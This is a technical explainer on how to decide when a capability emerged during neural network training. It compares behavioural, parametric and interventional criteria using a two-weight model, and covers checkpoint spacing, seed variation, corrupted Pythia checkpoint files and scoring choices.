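# How to decide whether and when a capability emerged during neural network training

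## Three ways to say when a capability emerged

A neural network starts training as a large collection of random numbers and gains abilities along the way, such as finishing a sentence, adding two three-digit numbers, or translating from Greek. Researchers call the arrival of an ability emergence, particularly when it looks sudden, and much machine learning research tries to determine when it happened. Developers may want to know this so they can tell which saved version of a model first needed a safety test, while scientists may want to look for what changed inside the network at that moment.

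Here, a capability is a task that a network can or cannot do, stated together with its inputs and a rule for passing. Even for a clearly defined task, the date depends on what counts as emergence, so the statement "the model learned to add at step 40,000" is incomplete without a criterion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that a change in behaviour and the internal change behind it need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. A test score can jump after the mechanism that produces it has been developing gradually for a long time.

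### The parts of a network and of a training run

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the network processes an input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from an input, so they vary between inputs. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters at one step of training, and anyone dating a capability after the fact has only the checkpoints to work with. A run is one complete training, and a number called the seed fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights.

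Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of activations for each token from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. At the end, the network turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

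*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends back to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. After "A B ... A", it therefore raises the logit of B, whatever A and B are. Induction heads form during a short stretch early in training, when the network also becomes much better at using a long context. This has made them the standard test case for dating when a capability emerged.

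A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some variable from a network's activations, such as whether the sentence just processed was true. If the probe succeeds, the variable is readable from those activations. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe alone does not show that the network uses the variable. A variable counts as used if editing it changes the output.

### Behaviour, parameters and interventions

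Under the behavioural criterion, a capability emerges when a test score rises suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) applies this criterion directly. It tracks the probability that the model assigns to the correct token during a single training run, and takes the small interval in which that probability climbs sharply as the point of emergence. The criterion requires only a task and the checkpoints' outputs, and it is the closest of the three to what people ordinarily mean by being able to do something.

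Under the parametric criterion, a capability emerges when the parameters, or something they determine, change markedly. This could be a structure, such as an induction head, or the geometry of the loss, meaning how the loss varies as one moves away from the current weights. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) base their definition on this idea. They require that performance on a task improve nonlinearly, that several tasks improve together, and that the network acquire a structure underlying the data, whose learning tracks the improvement. On their account, the structure is what emerges, and the jump in capability is its observable sign. They tested the definition on a transformer trained on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties go with which things (for example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot). The network's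 performance on narrower tasks began to climb once it had learned the grammar and the rules. The definition is a hybrid because it requires a jump in the score as well as a structure, whereas a purely parametric claim could omit the jump.

The interventional criterion is based on how the rest of the network uses an internal state. By this criterion, a capability emerges when editing that state begins to change the readout as the task requires. The readout is the output quantity used to measure the edit's effect. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) uses the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. The edit adds a vector to the residual stream along the direction a probe uses to read the variable. Xun counts the edit as causal only if it moves the readout further than random edits of the same size at the same place.

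Whichever criterion someone picks, the onset is the first checkpoint that meets it, provided the later checkpoints go on meeting it.

All of this concerns one network changing over time, whereas much of the public argument about emergence compares networks of different sizes. The much-cited definition by Wei and colleagues, for example, covers abilities that are absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts a typical case, in which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. All three networks had finished training, so the scores don't show whether the largest model learned addition in its first week of training or its last.

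*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly lists finite-size transitions and training-time transitions separately among the things real jumps can reflect. In practice, people confuse the two because they interact. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that the average number of steps before a capability appears falls as the model grows. Suppose a small network needs 30,000 steps to acquire a skill and a large one needs 10,000. If someone compares them after 20,000 steps, the skill will seem to require a larger network, even though the small one would acquire it with 10,000 more steps.

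### A network with two weights

The criteria can lead to different conclusions even when applied correctly, as a network small enough to solve by hand shows. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network multiplies x by a weight a to get a hidden value h = ax, then multiplies h by a second weight b to get the output y = abx. The correct output is x, so training should bring ab to 1. The loss is (1 − ab)²/2, and both weights start at 0.01.

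Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, study a family of models that includes this one. They work with gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small. Each weight then moves at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss in its own direction:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The speed of each weight is proportional to the size of the other. While both are tiny neither can move much, and as one grows it speeds up its partner, an effect that Nam and colleagues call dynamical feedback. Now write u for the product ab, which is all that matters to the output. By the product rule,

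du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(1 − u).

One more fact closes the equation. Multiplying da/dt by a gives the same thing as multiplying db/dt by b, so the difference a² − b² never changes. It starts at zero, hence the weights stay equal throughout, and a² + b² is just 2u. That leaves

du/dt = 2u(1 − u),

which is the logistic equation. Starting from u = 0.0001, its solution is u(t) = 1/(1 + 9999e^(−2t)), a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. At t = 3 the product is still below 0.04, and by t = 6 it has reached 0.94. (Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001 one unit of t is a thousand steps.)

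On a behavioural test with a pass mark of ab > 0.5, the network acquires its one capability at t = 4.61, when 9999e^(−2t) = 1. The curve for u happens to be steepest at the same point, so looking for the sharpest rise in the score would give the same time.

A parametric answer is the time when the weights move fastest. With a = b, the speed of each weight is a(1 − a²), which peaks at a² = 1/3. The product ab = a² reaches 1/3 at t = 4.26.

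To get an interventional answer, we add a fixed amount, say 1, to the hidden value h, which changes the output by b. This edit changes the output by 0.01 at the start of training and by 1 at the end. It reaches half its final effect at t = 4.06, when b = 0.5 and ab is only 0.25.

| Criterion | What one looks for | Value of ab | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Fixed-size edit to h has half its final effect | 0.25 | 4.06 |
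| Parametric | Weights move fastest | 0.33 | 4.26 |
| Behavioural | ab passes 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.61 |

None of the spread between the dates comes from noise. The gap between the interventional and behavioural dates is half the natural logarithm of 3, about 0.55, for any starting point, as long as the weights start small and equal. Starting both weights at 0.001 delays every date by 2.30 but doesn't change the gaps.

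The order of the internal and behavioural changes depends on the thresholds, so the table doesn't establish a rule that internal changes come first. A pass mark of 0.1 puts the behavioural date at 3.51, earlier than any other date in the table, and a pass mark of 0.9 puts it at 5.70. Moving the pass mark shifts the date by more than switching criteria does. With sparser checkpoints, saved only at whole numbers of t, all the criteria in the table would give the same onset, 5.

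The behavioural date also depends on the choice of score. Under gradient flow, any network's loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of its weights. The loss therefore drops fastest when the weights move fastest, which in this network is at time 4.26, and a researcher who used training loss as the behavioural measure would find that the behavioural and parametric dates are the same.

Kyunghyun Cho's blog post *Defining emergence* defines emergence as a place where a measured quantity y changes more steeply over a controlled quantity x than it does anywhere else. A claim of emergence is weak if it holds for only one choice of x and y, and strong if it survives reasonable changes of axis, such as replacing the number of updates with the overall size of the weights, which also tends to grow through training. In the two-weight network, the product u does follow an S-shaped curve over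 time, but that shape doesn't survive such changes. Plotted against the size of the weights, the square root of a² + b², u is a parabola that gets steadily steeper until training ends. If we instead plot the logarithm of u against time, the fastest growth comes at t = 0.

Nam and colleagues describe an extension of this model in which each of many skills has its own pair of weights and more frequent skills are learned first. Once calibrated on a single skill, the extended model tracked when the other skills appeared in a real two-layer network as training time, data or the number of parameters varied. This is decent support for the shape of the curve, although the task was an artificial set of parity puzzles and the skills were already built into the model. It gives no reason to expect gaps of 0.55 or 0.35 elsewhere, and nobody can write down the equivalent of b for a large network.

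### Choosing the unit

The date of 4.06 depends on the choice to treat an edit of size 1 as the same edit at every checkpoint. At the start of training the hidden value is ±0.01, so adding 1 changes it by a hundred times its normal magnitude and puts the network in a state that no input would produce. By the end the hidden value is ±1, so an edit of size 1 is no larger than its normal magnitude.

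A natural repair is to scale the edit to how much h varies across inputs. Because x is ±1, the standard deviation of h is a, so an edit of one standard deviation moves the output by a times b, which is u. The effect of the edit then follows the same curve as the score and reaches half its final value at t = 4.61, so this change of unit makes the interventional date the same as the behavioural date.

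Both units are valid, but they measure different things. The fixed edit isolates b, which is how strongly the later part of the network responds to the hidden value. The standardised edit measures how much the hidden value contributes over the range it actually takes. A report that an internal state "became causal" at some step is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the unit. In large networks, a baseline of random edits helps researchers tell whether the network uses the hidden value or the edit merely disturbed it, though Xun notes that researchers rarely match these baselines to the real edit in size and location. Even with a matched baseline, researchers still have to choose the size of the edit.

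Rescaling the weights shows the same dependence. If we multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10, their product does not change, so the network gives the same output for every input and no behavioural test can tell the two versions apart. But the fixed edit of size 1 now moves the output by b/10, which never exceeds 0.1. A researcher might have decided in advance to call the hidden value used once an edit of size 1 moved the output by 0.5. That rule gives a date of 4.06 for the original checkpoints and no date for the rescaled ones. Comparing each effect with its own final value restores the date, but only because the factor of ten is the same at every checkpoint. Rescaling does not change the effect of the standardised edit, since 10a times b/10 is still ab.

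Rescaling a single checkpoint shows a problem with the parametric criterion. At t = 3, the weights a and b are each about 0.2. Changing a to 2 and b to 0.02 creates the largest recorded parameter change of the run, but the network's abilities stay the same. The raw distance the weights travel is therefore poor evidence that a capability emerged. A parametric claim needs a quantity that such rescaling does not change, which is one reason researchers look for structures instead of just tracking distances.

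The weights still matter, because two networks can compute the same function but differ in how soon they will gain a new capability. This difference is visible only in their parameters. For example, if training starts from a = 0.1 and b = 0.001 instead of a = b = 0.01, the initial function is the same because the product is still 0.0001. But a² − b² is now about 0.01 instead of zero, the larger weight immediately starts increasing the smaller one, and the product passes 0.5 at about t = 2.98 instead of 4.61.

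### Readable before used

A small change to the example distinguishes what a probe can recover from what the network uses. If we hold a at 1 and train only b, again starting from 0.01, the hidden value equals x at every checkpoint. A probe can therefore recover x perfectly from t = 0 onward.

Only b changes, following db/dt = 1 − b, so b = 1 − 0.99e^(−t). Adding 1 to the hidden value (now also one standard deviation) moves the output by 0.01 at the start and by 0.5 at t = 0.68. In the meantime, the probe can read x fully, but the output hardly reflects it. A researcher with only the probe would conclude that the capability emerged before training began.

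The original network also has this property, since without noise the sign of 0.01x is as easy to read as the sign of x. Freezing a only removes the suspicion that the signal was too weak for the later weight to use. Xun reports the same order of events in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Probes succeeded from the earliest checkpoint studied, but edits along the direction the probes read mostly had no more effect than random edits.

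The frozen version also lacks the sudden rise. With only one weight moving there is no feedback, so b climbs fastest at t = 0 and then slows. Nam and colleagues contrast this pattern with the delayed rise of the two-weight case. Yet the network still ends up able to do the task, and crosses the same pass mark of 0.5 on the way. A strict reading of the behavioural criterion, which requires a sudden rise, would imply that nothing emerged. If the question is whether a model can do a task yet, the pass mark is the part of the criterion that matters, and how abruptly the model reaches it is a separate finding.

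### When a smooth change crosses a pass mark

Pass marks can also make a change look abrupt. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) gives a simple example. Three tasks share two weights, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The output is a + b for task A, a for task B, and 1 − b for task C. Training uses only task A, whose target is 1.3. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2 raises both weights by 0.2.

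Task B counts as correct when its output exceeds 0.3. The step raised its margin, the output minus 0.3, from −0.1 to +0.1, so correctness went from 0 to 1. If we divide the same update into ten equal parts, each part raises the margin by the same 0.02, but correctness stays at 0 for the first five parts and changes to 1 on the sixth. The network also gained the ability to do task B from an update that did not target it, and the same update lowered the output for task C from 0.9 to 0.7.

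Wang concludes that we read correctness off a continuous quantity and that the network does not store it separately. That must be right for this example, but a sharp rise can also occur without a threshold. In the two-weight network, the product u accelerates on its own and follows an S-shaped curve, although its equation contains no threshold. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the margin as well as correctness.

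The margin can also change a lot while accuracy stays the same. In another of Wang's experiments, a small recurrent network that had already mastered four skills received further training that rewarded only correct answers. Each update divided 60 practice episodes among the skills. Giving one skill 30 or 45 episodes, instead of an equal 15, shrank the margins on the other three without lowering their accuracy. Giving it all 60 cut their accuracy by 39 percentage points relative to equal sharing. Accuracy alone would have missed the harm at 30 and 45 episodes, and it can likewise miss early progress on a skill the network is still learning.

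### Whether a jump deserves the name

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling such events emergence. In their field, the science of complex systems, the word has an older and stricter meaning. At a minimum, emergence requires that a system come to have a shorter description in terms of coarse-grained variables, and that this description still predict the system's behavior without the underlying details. Their standard example is a fluid. One could track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics uses only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure.

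On this view, a capability can emerge without a jump in performance, because the definition does not mention abrupt change. A jump is also not enough to show emergence. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its final control loop, but nobody would call the resulting leap in performance emergence. Krakauer and colleagues are particularly suspicious of claims that abilities emerged in language models. A gas consists of near-identical parts that follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts each component of a network individually using an enormous amount of text. A striking ability may therefore just be the result of very thorough programming by data. They want evidence from inside the network, because behaviour alone cannot show whether this is so.

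By their standard, the two-weight network shows a jump but no emergence. The single equation for u is a compact description that predicts the output without reference to the separate weights. But that equation holds from t = 0, so no new description becomes available at t = 4.61 or at any of the other dates.

They are more favorable to a case without a sudden jump. A transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which would be the kind of compressed model they ask for. But they stop short of fully accepting this case, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they see only weak evidence that the network's predictions depended on it.

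Part of the objection is to the word "emerged", and writing "acquired" instead meets that part. A developer still needs to know which checkpoint to test, whichever word is used. Changing the word doesn't answer the other part of the objection, which is that a sharp rise in a score is not evidence that the network has reorganised itself. The definition by Lubana and colleagues partly answers this by requiring a learned structure, so researchers have to look for what the improving tasks have in common. This is still less than complexity scientists ask for, because a structure can help with several tasks without yielding a reduced description that predicts the network's behaviour by itself. If someone writes that addition emerged at step 40,000 and means only that the score went up there, many readers will think they are claiming much more.

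## Fixing the task, the checkpoints and the number of training runs

In the two-weight network, the behavioural date changed with the pass mark, so anyone who chooses the pass mark after seeing the curve also chooses the date. Xun fixed the checkpoints, thresholds and decision rules before collecting any results, warning that adjusting thresholds afterwards can make noise look like emergence. Such a plan has to specify the task and its pass rule, the axis, the checkpoints, how long a pass must last, and the number of training runs.

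For example, suppose we want to find out when indirect object identification emerged in the language model Pythia-160M. The model gets a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom got home, Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". We could plan to test every public checkpoint up to step 10,000 on a fixed set of prompts, and to repeat the test on ten training runs with different random seeds. A checkpoint would pass if it gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 80% of the prompts, but we would count the pass only if the next two checkpoints also reach 80%.

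### The task and its pass rule

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied this task in Pythia. They compared only the two names, so guessing scores 50%. Pythia-160M starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later climbs close to 100%. A pass mark of 50% would be a poor choice because an untrained network would pass about half the time.

At the low point, the model gave the right name a probability of about 1.2% and the wrong name 2.4%. On average, the right name ranked about 29th in the vocabulary. A model can therefore give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one while giving many other words higher probabilities than either. Requiring the right name to be the top prediction defines a different capability, which can't emerge earlier than the one defined by comparing the two names.

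The test inputs matter as much as the scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to count from one number to another on sequences of length 30 or less. One-layer networks counted almost perfectly at length 30, but all of them failed at length 60, regardless of width. Whether these networks "learned to count" therefore depends on the sequence length, which the phrase doesn't specify.

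### Steps, tokens or model size

Training curves usually have steps or tokens on the horizontal axis. These are interchangeable in the current Pythia models, because every step uses 2,097,152 tokens, but they were not in the original release. Three of the early models used batches of about 4 million tokens and took 71,500 steps instead of 143,000, according to EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, in documentation archived at Ecosyste.ms. EleutherAI relabelled their checkpoints to match the other models, so the checkpoint labelled step 1000 comes from step 500. It was trained on as much text as the others at step 1000, but with half as many updates.

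If the axis shows model size instead, each point comes from a separate training run with its own random choices, so points can differ by chance.

### What the checkpoint grid can resolve

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. If a model fails a test at step 2,000 and passes it at step 3,000, the capability's onset lies somewhere within those 2.1 billion tokens. The onset is best reported as an interval, as in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), which gives the gap between the last evaluation that failed and the first that passed.

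The dip in indirect object identification shows how wide the interval can be. Dahiya and Blondin found that the official Pythia-160M had its lowest accuracy at step 2,000. If there is only one dip, its true bottom could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. They also examined a separately trained copy with checkpoints every 50 steps. Its low point came at step 2,850, which is within that interval, so the two results don't conflict. According to teys7007's model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the copy also used a different seed from the official run, so some of the difference could be real variation between runs.

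Xun used only eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, with widening gaps between them. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the edit helped significantly at step 8,000 but did no better than random edits at steps 4,000 and 16,000. The effect could have lasted anywhere from a few steps to nearly 12,000. It could also be chance. Xun tested 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and about one should exceed the cutoff of two standard deviations on the positive side by luck. Xun makes no claim about the effect's timing.

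An event can also happen before the first checkpoint. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 pieces of Python, such as the keyword "for", through 35 checkpoints of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam expected the model's response to each piece to concentrate in a small share of the neurons over these checkpoints. For 167 of them, this had already happened by the first checkpoint, 0.2% of the way through training, so one can conclude only that it happened before then.

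Saving checkpoints more often helps only if the measurement can distinguish neighbouring ones. Wilam checked this by building two versions of the test prompts, with different surrounding code, and comparing their results at the same checkpoint. Over the first 4% of training, the typical change across 1,000 steps fell from 8.6 to 3.6 times the disagreement between the two versions. The checkpoint spacing therefore limited how precisely changes could be dated, and saving more checkpoints would have helped.

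Retraining a model to get checkpoints missing from the original run does not reproduce that run exactly. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, retrained Pythia-70M from its published starting weights on the same data. After 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity between the new weights and the published ones was 0.93, where 1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction. The step at which a capability emerges in the retrained copy may therefore differ from the step at which it emerged in the original run.

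### Checking the checkpoint files

All of this assumes that a file labelled step 4,000 holds the weights from step 4,000. Li and Xun each found that this assumption failed for the standard version of Pythia-2.8B, because public checkpoints with different step labels held identical weights.

Li traced five generations of the model. In the newest, each checkpoint of the standard version included the weights in several file formats. The weights in the single-file formats were the same at every step and nearly matched those of a finished sibling model, which EleutherAI had meant to train on deduplicated text (text with near-copies removed). The weights in the format split over several files changed from step to step, but they were copies of the sibling's. A researcher who loaded a single file would have found an almost finished model at step 0 and might have concluded that every capability was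 there from the start. A researcher who loaded the split files would have seen a plausible curve, but for the sibling model.

Xun caught the fault with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that in practice differs whenever the contents differ. The check computes a hash of the weights at every checkpoint and rejects the set if any two match. Checking file sizes or confirming that the model loads would not reveal the problem. Catching the split files also requires comparing their hashes with the sibling model's, because their weights did differ between steps within the one model. Li found no corruption in the sibling or in the older "v0" release, and reported that EleutherAI was fixing the damaged files.

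Comparing hashes cannot catch every fault. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that the public file for Boltz-2, a model of protein structure, lacked 128 parameters that its code expects. The software fills in missing parameters with random numbers and the model runs normally, so measurements of its activations would be partly noise. Checking the file's list of parameters against the code's list would reveal the missing ones.

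### How long a pass must last

Scores can fall as well as rise during training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that networks dropped back below 95% test accuracy long after they had learned their task. Labeling every checkpoint below 95% as "before the transition" would have put some very late checkpoints in that group, so the study used the first time each run reached 95% instead. But a first crossing can be a fluke, so a dating rule usually requires the score to stay above the threshold for a while.

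*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) requires at least 50% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints, and repeats the analysis with thresholds from 30% to 70% and with five and ten consecutive checkpoints. When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, the same number of them can cover very different amounts of training. In Pythia, three consecutive checkpoints starting at step 4 cover 12 steps, while three starting at step 4,000 cover 2,000. Stating the required duration in steps or tokens is safer.

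Requiring the score to stay up until training ends doesn't work at the last checkpoint, where the condition is automatically met. Wilam describes a similar problem in estimating when each construct's most responsive neurons stopped changing. The method compared each checkpoint with a later one. Near the end of training, only nearby checkpoints were left to compare, so the neurons looked stable, and 12 constructs all seemed to settle at the same late checkpoint.

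Wilam then tightened the rule. A date now required an observed crossing, with at least one checkpoint below the mark before it and at least two checkpoints after it. Wilam gave no date to crossings too close to the end and recorded them as censored, meaning that the data ended before anyone could tell whether the construct had settled. Under the new rule, none of the 169 constructs settled. To check that the rule could detect settling, Wilam added artificial settling events to the real curves. The rule detected 99% of the abrupt ones and produced no false dates in 338 unaltered curves. Wilam made the correction after seeing the data, which weakens it as a preregistered test, but logged each change and tested the final rule.

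Requiring several passes in a row also gives less protection against false onsets than it seems to. If pure noise had a 5% chance of passing at each of 48 independent readings, three passes in a row would occur somewhere among them less than 1% of the time. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured the real rate by shuffling the correct answers and running their whole procedure on the shuffled data. The three-in-a-row rule found a false onset in 12–17% of cases, and requiring five in a row reduced this to 4–7%. These rates are higher than independence would predict because neighbouring readings resemble each other, so a pass by chance tends to be followed by others.

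Their readings came from successive layers of one network, so those percentages can't be assumed to hold for checkpoints. But successive checkpoints also share most of their weights, so the same problem probably arises. The same remedy applies, which is to shuffle the answers, keep each shuffle the same at every checkpoint, and count how often the complete dating rule finds an onset that isn't there.

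### Two clusters of runs

Researchers usually plot a single run at each model size, or the average of a few. To see what this practice hides, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with 250 seeds at each network size for counting and 200 for addition. The addition networks wrote their answers backwards, with position hints. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every token matched.

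Different seeds gave differently shaped curves. On counting, runs with seed 93 jumped from failure to success between neighbouring sizes, while runs with seed 205 improved steadily, even though the data and settings were the same. This happened because at many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one near failure and one with high scores.

When scores form two clusters, the mode (the most common score) stays in the failing cluster while most runs fail, then jumps to the other cluster once successes become more common than failures. The mean changed more smoothly because it follows the proportion of successes. Zhao and colleagues also tracked the share of addition runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs. Both were rising gradually at the size where the mode jumped.

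The only real discontinuity was between two and three layers, where the successful cluster abruptly appeared. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only in larger networks, so someone with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a network has to be.

Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters by itself, since a single wrong token makes a nearly correct answer count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over examples. This score has no threshold, but the runs still formed two clusters.

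Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they approximated it by retraining part of an existing one. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another reached 25%, the score for guessing, or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently reached that level with only 10%.

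A histogram can show two humps by chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test to the losses. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the data and measures the largest gap between its cumulative curve and that of the data. For the 10% mixture, a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap as large as the observed one less than once in a thousand times. The general language-modelling loss formed one smooth peak across 80 seeds, which suggests that the clusters are specific to the task and not caused by noise in training as a whole.

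A run could join the upper MMLU cluster just by learning to give a valid answer, so the result is partly about format. The 80 restarts also shared most of their pretrained weights, and full runs might vary more or in other ways. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of shared weights in an experiment on English grammar by training networks from scratch. They tested whether a network that turns statements into questions moves the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds got every test sentence right and some got every one wrong. The three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy.

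### How changing odds look like a jump

Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the share of successful runs rises steadily over five model sizes.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Mean score | 13.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | tie | 90% | 90% |
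| One run per size, an example | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mean rises in a straight line, but the single runs appear to show a threshold between the second and third sizes. Multiplying the probabilities shows that 57% of such experiments would produce one clean jump, which could fall in any of the four gaps between sizes. In another 41%, the score would drop at least once as the model grew. Reusing the same seed at every size does not help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

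Within a training run, by contrast, a network that has acquired a skill usually keeps it. If the skill appears suddenly in every run but at a random time in each, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* suggests for some skills, the average over runs rises smoothly and hides the jumps. It is better to date the skill's emergence in each run separately, then report the spread of the dates and the share of runs in which it never emerged.

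### How many runs are enough

If a share p of runs succeeds, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, the chance that three runs all fail is 0.7³ = 34%. Eight runs give a 94% chance of at least one success and nine give 96%, so a researcher who wants at least a 95% chance needs nine runs.

| Share of runs that succeed | Chance that three runs all fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
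|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 80% | 1% | 2 |

By the same formula, three runs would all fail 5% of the time even if 63% of runs succeeded, so three failures can't rule out a skill that most runs acquire. Agreement between three runs is also weak evidence that there is only one cluster. At p = 0.3, all three land in the same cluster 37% of the time, and the researcher sees no sign of a second.

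One successful run shows that the training setup can produce the capability, but measuring how often it does takes many more runs. If the true rate is 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 80 runs and 6 with 200. This is why Zhao and colleagues needed so many runs.

Fewer runs are enough when the event always happens and only its timing varies. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found tight confidence intervals for the timing across three seeds in each of six training configurations. Timing can vary more for other events. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, the step at which models acquired hard tasks typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps between three seeds. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine more runs of Pythia-160M and found the below-chance dip in all of them. This is good evidence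 that the dip is common, though if 72% of runs had the dip, it would still appear in all nine 5% of the time.

Those extra runs came from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added nine seeds at each of five model sizes and found language-model training largely stable, with some exceptions. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues, who also found that general loss varied smoothly while particular skills split into clusters. Anyone using the two smallest sizes should check which files they have. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned note on the suite, the original 14M and 31M models available until February 2026 were trained on deduplicated text and the other nine seeds on the standard text, so comparing them changed both the data and the seed.

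The largest models are usually trained only once. A developer can still use the checkpoints from that run to determine when a capability emerged in it, but not whether another run with the same settings would acquire the capability at the same step, or at all.

### Adding a null test and a transfer task

A plan can require more than a lasting pass. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed that a change should count as a "candidate capability emergence" only if it also passes a robustness test and a comparison with a null model, under rules that the researchers fixed before analysing the data, and if performance improves on a held-out transfer task.

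Their proposal represents the model's skills as a geometric picture. Each basic skill is a point, a line joins two skills when the model can relate them, and a filled patch represents a joint skill that needs all the skills around its edge. A piece is included at a given checkpoint only if its score, and the score of everything on its boundary, reaches a threshold. Each score is the median over several prompt wordings and random seeds. A change in the picture is a candidate for emergence if it creates or removes a separate part, a loop or a cavity.

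The geometry alone establishes little, because acquiring one isolated skill adds a separate part and so would qualify. The count of loops is also the same whether a loop disappears because the model forgot one of the loop's lines or because it learned the joint skill that fills the loop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they add the other conditions. They ran no experiment on a real model.

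The two conditions are useful even without the geometry. For indirect object identification, the null test could be the shuffled-answer procedure, with a limit set in advance on how often the dating rule may find a false onset. The null test matters most when the pass mark is close to chance. The transfer task could use new names and sentence patterns. A transfer test would catch cases like the one-layer counting networks, which pass at length 30 but would fail at length 60.

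Liu and colleagues leave the null model, the statistic and the cutoff to each study, so two teams could follow the rule correctly and disagree about the same model. The transfer condition also means that the date marks when the model can do the task in more than one form, rather than when it can first do it. That suits a claim that a network has learned something general, but it is too strict for a developer looking for the first checkpoint that needs a safety test, because a model that can carry out a dangerous task in only one form already needs testing.

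## Choosing a score that can show a real jump

Researchers who agree on the task, the checkpoints and the number of runs can still disagree about whether a capability arrived suddenly if they score the answers differently. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 9724, and an early checkpoint answers 3 while a later one answers 9725. Exact match gives credit only for a perfect answer, so both checkpoints score zero. A score that counts correct digits gives the later one three out of four. Between the two checkpoints, the exact-match curve is flat while the digit curve rises.

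Most of the debate over scoring is about finished models of different sizes, but the arguments also apply to checkpoints from a single run. They concern the score on the graph's vertical axis, so they hold whether the horizontal axis shows model size or training steps.

### How the scaling literature defined emergence

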